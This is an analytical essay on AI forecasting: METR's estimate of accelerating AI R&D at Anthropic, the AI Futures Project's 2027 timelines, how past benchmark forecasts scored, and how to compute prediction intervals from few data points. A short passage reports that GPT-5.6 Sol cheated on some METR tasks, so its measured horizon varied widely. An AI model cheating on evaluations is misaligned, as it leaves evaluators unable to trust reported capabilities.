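AI could change the trend again by speeding up AI research. METR looked for direct evidence of this inside Anthropic in autumn 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by anything from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

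The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of analysis could bring the estimate well below the interval. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

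The shape of the change is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change in slope. The unreleased models are evidence against this, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores without the mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fitted well. Two of the unreleased models had the same dates as public models and scored within 1.7 points of them. dprkay took them to be versions of those public models, in which case they add little independent evidence.

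Time horizons provide a rough check. If an index rises in step with the logarithm of the horizon, as Ho and colleagues found, then progress 1.9 times as fast would shorten a four-month doubling time to 2.1 months. The 1.4-fold speedup for all developers would shorten it to 2.9 months. Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time of 3.6 months is longer than either, though it also covers public models and an earlier period.

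METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

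### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall rate of progress. Progress comes from both training compute and better methods, so if compute keeps to its old trend, methods must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery varies with

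√(labor × experimental compute)

Researchers need 4 to 9 times as much labor to discover things 2 to 3 times as fast with the same experimental compute. Cotra raised this to about 10 times because the easiest discoveries are made first. The apparent match with the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff had reported is weak evidence, because those reports came from informal polls that staff answered with emoji.

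In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the AI contribution is probably much smaller. METR had ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not experimental compute, and a company has good reason to give its researchers more experimental compute when they become more productive. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, that accounts for about a third of a 1.9-fold speed-up, or nearly two thirds of a 1.4-fold one.

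Tadepalli also finds the reported productivity gains hard to believe. Even a sevenfold gain would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the latest AI. Tadepalli calculates that this makes them about 1.3 times as productive with AI, and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. That estimate is probably too low, because OpenAI's question compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2, itself a capable model, rather than with no AI. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher, though not by much.

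### One estimate and a forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly moved and that they felt somewhat more confident. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9 gives about the same figure.) Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

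The forecasters used the new estimate to filter their model's runs. Each run draws values for uncertain quantities, such as how fast AI's research judgment improves, and simulates the resulting future. They kept the model and its distributions unchanged but counted only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. They define such a researcher as AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up.

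They also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the forecast later, because most of the futures that reached 1.7 in November had been growing faster than that. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters combined these results with their own judgment and concluded that such a researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

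The filter relies heavily on one uncertain number, because it treats METR's estimate of 1.7 as exact. In a simplified example, the true speed-up is either 1.2 or 1.7, and the old model gives 1.7 a probability of 4%. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 suggests a standard error of perhaps 25%. With that much error, an estimate of 1.7 is 2.6 times as likely when the true speed-up is 1.7 as when it is 1.2. This should raise the probability of 1.7 from 4% to about 10%, but filtering raises it to 100%.

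If the forecaster stops trusting the old model and starts from even odds, the same estimate raises the probability of a 1.7-fold speed-up to 72%. A model that assigned under 4% to something that may well have happened deserves less trust, and Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in theirs without reaching strong conclusions. But if the model was wrong, there is less reason to rely on its account of what follows such a speed-up, and the February date depends on that account.

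The median filtered future also implies something others can test, that AI's research judgment already matched a typical researcher's in September 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test from METR's November update in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR staff found none of them useful. Designing evaluations is only one kind of research, and Anthropic's unreleased models may be better, but the result counts somewhat against the filtered model.

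The simpler extrapolations are less independent than their agreement suggests. Several use Anthropic's data on its recent progress, its staff's reported productivity, or the share of its research that AI does. An error in how Anthropic measures itself could affect all of those.

### What could slow the trend

Diminishing returns could make even a large boost to research temporary. In a simple extension of Cotra's model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency S is

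g = k √(labor × experimental compute) / S^φ

where φ sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI suddenly makes researchers ten times as productive, g rises by a factor of √10, or 3.2. Efficiency then improves faster, the remaining ideas get harder sooner, and the boost fades. If the number of researchers grows by 50% a year and experimental compute grows fourfold, g is only 1.4 times its old value a year later.

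To keep progress at the higher speed, AI has to multiply researchers' work by ever larger factors. It might, because better models help more in building their successors. Nobody knows whether this feedback is stronger than diminishing returns. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

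Reinforcement learning may also run out of room to expand, as Hilton argued. If spending on it grows tenfold a year while the whole training budget grows fourfold, its share of the budget grows 2.5 times a year and goes from 5% to 50% in two and a half years. Growth in the budget is limited too, because continuing to scale up compute after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

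Progress may be slower on work that a program cannot check, because reinforcement learning is harder to use there. Newsroom America notes that success in such work may be ill-defined or take a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Naam found a widening gap between forecasts and real research tasks, which fits this explanation. But the evidence of slower growth at OpenAI covers only June to October 2026, so it has the same weakness as early evidence of a speed-up.

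Forecasters weigh these forces differently. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

Companies and governments could also decide to slow down, possibly because of the forecasts. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. Lifland and colleagues also want a pause or a slower pace. Their 2027 dates assume that neither happens, so the forecast could be right about the technology even if the predicted AI does not arrive on time.

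## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Nobody can score the 2027 forecasts yet, but many shorter-range ones have resolved. Some came from surveys of experts and skilled forecasters, and others from extending a trend line. On AI benchmarks, the forecasts from most surveys were too low, while the accuracy of the trend-line forecasts depended heavily on which years the forecaster used to fit the line.

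### Surveys of experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of its 172 questions to resolve. Four were about AI, and the table shows the probability each group had given to what happened:

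| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' four errors probably weren't independent. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, which would be damning if the errors were independent. But if one misjudgment about language models caused all four, the chance of getting all of them wrong could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four probabilities.

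The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain their misses on AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat the rule either. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such a rule, so this is only modest evidence in favor of AI trend lines.

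The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025 it asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

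The apparent four years of progress in a few weeks is based on a test of only 15 problems. The four leading models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 62% for its true success rate. The experts' forecasts were too low, but the sample is too small to show by how much.

### The three-hour horizon

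LEAP's survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026 asked respondents to forecast the longest AI time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a time horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

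The record was 1.5 hours when the panellists made their forecasts. The median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December implied 1.2 doublings, or about one every seven months. That matched METR's original trend, although METR had first raised the possibility of a faster one more than a year earlier. A four-month doubling time would have given 6.4 hours.

The experts were also partly mistaken about the present, because Mythos Preview came out in April and METR needed time to measure it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours for that measurement, so it is unclear whether the model passed the experts' median.

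Their longer forecast is harder to defend. The median expert gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030. Starting from 1.5 hours, even the old seven-month doubling trend reaches eight hours in September 2027. The experts must have either expected growth to slow sharply or answered the two questions without comparing them. The superforecasters' median of 2028 was much closer to that trend.

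### Todd's review of his own forecasts

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares his forecasts and other people's with 18 months of results. He had forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early. (That would be 8 problems out of 15, if the set was the same size as the one LEAP used.)

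He did better on the 80% time horizon, forecasting 6 hours for the end of 2026, with a range of about 5 to 9. He also forecast that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annualized revenue by then. That may prove too high, but he expects the result to fall inside his interval.

By Todd's count, the outcomes of three of his formal forecasts fell inside his intervals and two fell outside. Both misses predicted progress that was far too slow. If his intervals were well calibrated and the errors independent, he would miss two or more out of five about a quarter of the time with 80% intervals and 8% of the time with 90% intervals. The number of misses is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence, and their size is more informative. Some of the three forecasts he counts as hits also have not resolved yet.

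He gives two reasons for being slow. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale, not appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

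A single expert's interval also leaves out disagreement with other experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) finds that about half of the total variation in the forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from differences between experts. If the split is even, the pooled forecasts have a spread about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's.

The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. LEAP asked 277 experts a related question in August and September 2025 (*Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI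 had solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations.

A trend line would not have helped much, because AI had never solved such a problem and so there was no trend to extend. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

### A survey that came close

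The AI Digest, a website, asked 421 people at the start of 2025 to forecast the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results:

| Question | Record when asked | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
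| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two benchmark forecasts were nearly exact, one was too high and two were too low. That is a much better record than the LEAP panel's, and it qualifies Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI. But the respondents were an unusual group. They came mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Even they forecast only about half of the revenue the companies earned.

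Individual respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, and if anything slightly less accurate.

Other forecasts for the same year were too high. In the forecasting site Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median forecast from 15 people was 65.7%. The middle half of their combined distribution ran from 52% to 78.5%, well above the actual result of 40.7%. Even with good calibration, the result should fall outside that range half the time, so one miss doesn't prove bad calibration.

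FrontierMath also shows how much a two-point trend depends on which points are chosen. While the AI Digest survey was open, OpenAI's o3 raised the record from 2% to 24%. A forecaster at the end of 2025 could convert the scores to log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], and extend the year's trend by nine months. A starting score of 2%, the record before o3, gives a forecast of 91% for September 2026, close to the actual 94%. The forecast falls to 55% if the trend starts from o3's 24%.

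### Simple trends against people

In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. She later calculated what each trend had implied, starting from a horizon of 5 hours in early January. The seven-month doubling trend gave 16 hours, the four-month trend gave 43, and the 3.5-month pace of 2025 alone gave 54.

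The trends can be scored roughly against METR's November measurement. The table extends each trend to that month from two starting points, the one-hour horizon of March 2025 and the horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours.

| Doubling time | Forecast from March 2025 | Forecast from November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
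| 7 months | 7 hours | 16 hours |
| 4 months | 32 hours | 38 hours |
| 3.5 months | 52 hours | 51 hours |

The original seven-month trend, which used six years of data, was too low by a factor of almost four over 20 months. The four-month trend came within 20%, although it rested on a handful of models from 2024 and early 2025. The shorter record did better because the older data came from a period of slower growth that had ended. But the slope from an even shorter record, 2025 alone, overshot by nearly a factor of two.

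A forecast's starting point can matter as much as its slope. METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 17.4 hours in April 2026. A four-month doubling time from there gives 58 hours in November, more than twice what METR measured.

Cotra's median of 24 hours was closer than any of the forecasts in the table, but she had already abandoned it. After Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure them. The horizon was 27 hours in late November, so passing 100 would take almost two more doublings in six weeks. She based her revision on one very uncertain measurement, and so far it has made her forecast worse, though the comparison isn't exact because METR has changed its tasks since she wrote.

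Some outcomes are too uncertain to score forecasts against. According to Metavert, METR got a horizon of about 11 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded runs with cheating, and over 270 hours when it counted those runs as successes. METR endorsed none of these numbers. Someone could cite one of them in support of almost any forecast for mid-2026.

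Cotra also listed ten milestones for 2026, giving five about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her assessment as of 13 August. Of the easier five, AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest Olympiad problem, and had probably made a passable visual novel. It was on track to make a coherent four-minute video, and she was unsure whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Of the harder five, it had arguably met one by producing a publishable mathematics paper, and was far from being able to organise a wedding.

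Her probabilities imply four easy milestones and one hard one by the end of December, and the counts were already close to that with over four months left. She judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She also noted that she had chosen tasks easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

### AI 2027 and "What 2026 Looks Like"

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, was unusually specific, so people could check it early. Todd cites AI 2027's self-assessment that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed in April 2027 would happen between June 2027 and February 2028.

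The accuracy of individual predictions varies more than the grade suggests. Commenters on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best actual score was about 75%. The best score was still below 85% in December, so progress on the benchmark was at best little more than half as fast as predicted. The scenario's accelerating curve also put the 80% time horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5.2, released that December, reached 66 minutes. Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours in April 2026, which fits the slow end of the authors' range.

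Revenue, by contrast, grew faster than the scenario predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. An average over such different results depends on what the graders include, and here the graders were also the forecasters. Todd adds that the scenario described its authors' single most likely path, which was earlier than their median, so actual progress should be expected to run somewhat slower than the scenario.

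A commenter in *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* notes that AI 2027 describes its predictions as less grounded after the end of 2026. The commenter thinks even a sceptic would have disagreed little with the technical predictions before then. A good score so far is therefore weak evidence for the later predictions, which made the scenario famous.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, had already written *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story, in 2021. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sorts its claims. The technical ones mostly held up:

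- Text predictors became chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, then agents.
- By 2023, revenue could repay training runs costing over $100 million.
- The largest training run of 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

The political and cultural claims mostly failed. Kokotajlo expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split into ideological blocs, and AI that shifted people's political views. He has said that he was basically wrong about propaganda and probably wrong about persuasion. AI 2027 also forecast that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

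Nardo credits the technical successes partly to taking straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously. That is plausible, and predicting the move from chatbots to agents five years ahead was impressive. But the essay is famous because it did well. Nobody has collected and scored every comparable story written in 2021, as Silver did with published election forecasts, so we can't judge from this essay how often this kind of forecasting works.

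### Are the benchmarks the wrong thing to score?

Naam objects that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on METR's chart. His objection applies to all the benchmark forecasts above, including the accurate ones. His main evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November post on how coding agents affect the company's research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

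Naam's most dramatic comparison uses horizons at 80% success. For 1 September, he converts capability-index scores into a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures must be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

But METR never measured the 26.7 hours. Its November figure was 27 hours at 50% success, and on its earlier tasks the 80% horizon was roughly 4 to 10 times shorter than the 50% horizon. That suggests an 80% horizon of 3 to 7 hours, which is 13 to 34 times OpenAI's figure, not 133 times. Naam's other comparison, which uses the same models on both sides, gives 33 times, near the top of that range.

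At 50% success the gap is smaller still. A logistic curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at 2.8 hours (the geometric mean of two and four), crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is about 12 times as long. The gap depends on the success rate because tasks that are hard regardless of length lower the 80% horizon most. Critics of Naam suggested that some company tasks may be impossible. If 15% were, an agent would need 94% success on the rest to reach 80% overall. With a curve as shallow as OpenAI's seems to be, that would cut the 80% horizon by a factor of ten and the 50% horizon by a factor of less than two.

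OpenAI's hours aren't the same as METR's either. METR times people who are new to the task, and says its figures probably overestimate how long an expert with the relevant background would take. If OpenAI measures task length by the time its own researchers need, one of its hours equals several hours on METR's chart. If those researchers were three times as fast as the people METR times, the 12-fold gap would shrink to fourfold.

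A gap remains after these adjustments, and other evidence also suggests one. METR's tasks are self-contained and scored by a program, and AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result. METR's reviewers also rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its staff's own tasks, and none met the standard expected of an employee. METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

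Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon does not justify handing 27-hour jobs to agents. His case against the trend itself depends on his finding that the gap is growing. But OpenAI had said in September, in an earlier post also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If tasks of a given length get harder, measured horizons will grow more slowly than ability.

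In the same September post, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" and had met that goal on time. It meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, its agents were failing more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks. Both can be true because the goal was limited to well-defined tasks, so a forecaster who predicted either one could claim success.

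### How the record compares with election models

All the AI forecasts since 2022 concern the same run of progress. A forecaster who expected fast progress will look good on FrontierMath, time horizons and revenue all at once. Extra benchmarks therefore add little independent evidence of forecasting skill, much as extra states add little in a single presidential election.

| | Election models | AI forecasts |
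| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent outcomes | about one per election, 14 to 20 in a typical fit | very few, despite many benchmarks |
| Time to feedback | four years | months for short forecasts |
| Fitted parameters | 4 to 8 in the best-known models | usually 2 or 3 for a trend |
| Outcome | an official count | an estimate, often uncertain by a factor of two |
| Direction of error | both | mostly too low on benchmarks |

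AI forecasting most resembles election forecasting in having few independent outcomes, and AI forecasters may have even fewer. Elections bring new candidates and a new economy every four years, while AI benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 measured many of the same models, which developers had trained by similar methods.

The analogy with Fair's election model fails because METR's trend has fewer parameters. Fair's 1992 update fitted eight coefficients to 20 elections, whereas METR's trend fits two to about 15 models. None of the large misses in this record came from fitting too many coefficients. The LEAP medians came from judgment, and the seven-month doubling trend failed because growth sped up.

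Election modelling and AI forecasting both reward searching for a good fit to past data. An election modeller could try hundreds of equations and publish the one that matched past results. An AI forecaster has few coefficients to adjust but can choose the start date, the benchmark and the success rate. Readers add another selection effect by remembering whoever turned out to be right, which is partly why the four-month trend looks better today. AI companies also train models to do well on benchmarks, which helps to keep those trends going, whereas voters don't try to make election results fit Fair's equation.

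AI forecasts have been too low on most benchmarks, while the election models missed in both directions. Overfitting alone is as likely to make a slope too steep as too shallow, so the AI pattern suggests another cause, such as the expectation that fast growth would fade. But the benchmarks all reflect one run of progress, so a single error in the slope would push every forecast in the same direction. This makes the pattern weaker evidence than the number of misses implies. The pattern also doesn't hold for every quantity. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters in an earlier contest underestimated benchmarks but overestimated compute and the number of publications.

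Fast feedback is the AI forecaster's one clear advantage. Cotra could revisit a forecast after seven weeks, while Fair has to wait four years between presidential elections. But the feedback so far covers only a small range of growth. Time horizons doubled just under five times between March 2025 and November 2026. Getting from 27 hours to the 125-year horizon that the AI Futures Project has linked to fully automated coding would take another 13 doublings, and no one has scored a forecast over a range close to that large.

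## How to calculate an uncertainty interval from few data points

Forecasters can't yet check a forecast that runs 13 doublings ahead, so they have to calculate how wrong it might be. Two textbook formulas can give different uncertainty intervals for the same dozen models, one a factor of 2.6 either way and the other a factor of 10. The formulas differ only in whether they assume that a model above the trend raises the expected values for later models.

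In the invented example used throughout, twelve frontier models come out three months apart. Their time horizons double every four months and scatter around the trend line with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, or a factor of 1.4. The last model lies on the line, with a horizon of 2.6 hours. The line reaches month-long tasks (167 hours) after six more doublings, 24 months after the last model.

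### The regression interval

If the models scatter independently around a straight line, the prediction interval for a new model is

ŷ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here ŷ is the line's forecast in doublings, s is the estimated scatter, n is the number of models, x* is the forecast date and x̄ is the average release date. Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the release dates from x̄. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution, which has wider tails than the normal distribution to account for the uncertainty in s. For a 90% interval with 10 degrees of freedom, t is 1.81.

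The 1 under the square root covers the new model's scatter around the line, 1/n covers uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term covers uncertainty about its slope. The release dates run from month 0 to month 33, so x̄ is 16.5 and Sxx is 1,287, and the forecast is for month 57. The three terms are therefore 1, 0.08 and 1.27. The interval extends 1.81 × 0.5 × 1.54 = 1.39 doublings on either side of the forecast, which is a factor of 2.6 and gives a horizon between 64 and 438 hours.

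The forecaster turns this into a range of dates by finding when each edge of the interval crosses 167 hours. The upper edge crosses after 19 months and the lower edge after 30.

### Deviations that last

A random walk with drift treats the same 0.5 differently. Each model's horizon is the previous model's, plus an average gain, plus a random shock that every later model inherits. The forecast starts from the last model and adds the average gain τ times, where τ is the number of steps ahead. If the forecaster estimated the average gain from m past steps and the shocks have variance σ², the variance of the forecast error is

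σ² (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from new shocks, which would accumulate even if the forecaster knew the true average gain. The τ²/m term comes from having to estimate that average.

Twelve models give 11 past steps, and a forecast 24 months ahead covers 8 more. The term in brackets is then 8 + 5.8 = 13.8, which makes the standard error 1.86 doublings. The 90% range extends 3.4 doublings either side of the central forecast, a factor of about 10 in each direction. The horizon could therefore be anywhere from 16 hours to about 1,700 hours, and the date for month-long tasks could be 14 to 46 months away.

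Using a normal multiplier instead of Student's t would give a factor of 8. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, says this choice makes little difference in series of about 20 or more observations, but most AI trends have fewer.

### Which assumption suits AI models

AI progress has both temporary and lasting deviations from its trend. If METR happens to pick tasks that suit one model, that model's measured horizon will be too high, but the next model's may not be. When a developer finds a better training method, however, its later models use it too, and competitors soon copy it. Lasting shocks matter more in longer forecasts because only they accumulate. *Stochastic and deterministic trends*, part of an online forecasting textbook, calls the random-walk type of trend safer for long forecasts for the related reason that a fitted line assumes its slope will never change.

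A forecaster can't tell which kind they have from the scatter around the line. A random walk with shocks of 0.5 typically leaves a scatter of 0.48 around a line fitted to 12 points, so either process could have produced the scatter of 0.5 in the example.

The steps between neighbouring models are more informative. If the scatter is independent, a model above the line usually precedes a smaller gain, so neighbouring steps have a correlation of about −0.5, and the steps vary with a standard deviation of 0.71. In a random walk the correlation is zero and the standard deviation is 0.5. But the standard error of a correlation from 11 steps is about 0.3, so even this test often can't tell them apart. (When release dates are uneven, the variance of each shock should be in proportion to the gap between models.)

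Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, measured how much the standard error of a trend's slope is off when the scatter is misclassified. They fitted a straight line to 100 simulated observations of a random walk, and the slope's true error was 12 times the regression's standard error. The opposite mistake, treating independent scatter as a random walk, made the standard error about ten times too large. Both factors grow with the square root of the number of observations, so with 12 AI models they are roughly four and three.

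The regression and the random walk differ mainly in the width of their intervals for the slope. In the invented data, the regression gives a 90% interval for the doubling time of 3.6 to 4.5 months, and the random walk gives 2.9 to 6.3. The exponential fit in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* has a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months, which is narrow, as expected from a method that treats deviations from the trend as temporary.

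The random walk relies heavily on the last measurement. It starts from that value, and its average gain is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps. If the last model's measured horizon is too high by a factor of two, the forecast starts too high and rises too steeply. After 24 months it is too high by a factor of 3.3, compared with 1.5 for the regression forecast. A forecaster who believes shocks are lasting but distrusts the latest measurement can start from the average horizon of the last few models.

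The random-walk formula isn't a safe default for every series. Nau points out in *Notes on the random walk model* that its interval widens with the square root of the number of steps when the average gain is known, whereas the interval around a trend line widens only slowly. Chatfield warns against applying the square-root rule to other models, where it can be seriously wrong.

### A test on 53 technologies

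In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond tested the random-walk formula with hindcasts of the costs of technologies from transistors to Japanese beer. From each possible starting date, they used the previous five yearly changes to estimate the average change, then forecast the cost in every later year up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts.

The errors grew with distance much as τ + τ²/m predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied. The yearly changes had a positive correlation, so a good year tended to precede another good one. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a share θ of each year's shock carry over into the next. If K is the standard deviation of the steps, the error variance becomes

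K² [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

With θ at 0.63, this matched the errors well at nearly every distance. In the invented example, it changes the factor of 10 to 22 and the range of dates to 13–61 months. The formula is only approximate for short series, so those figures are rough.

This is much better evidence than any single trend can provide, but it has limitations. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit the same errors. Their estimates for individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, a value their tests rejected. Of their original 66 technologies, they also dropped the 13 that had shown no significant improvement over their whole history, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop, so the real errors would probably have been larger. Finally, they forecast costs in money, whereas time horizons are statistical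 estimates, as Nguyen and Fithian stress.

Forecast errors fell steadily as Farmer and Lafond used more past years, up to 16, which suggests that the underlying rates were fairly stable. Their data did include breaks in the trend, but these were too small or too rare to ruin the forecasts. With METR's data, however, including the years before 2024 made forecasts for 2026 worse.

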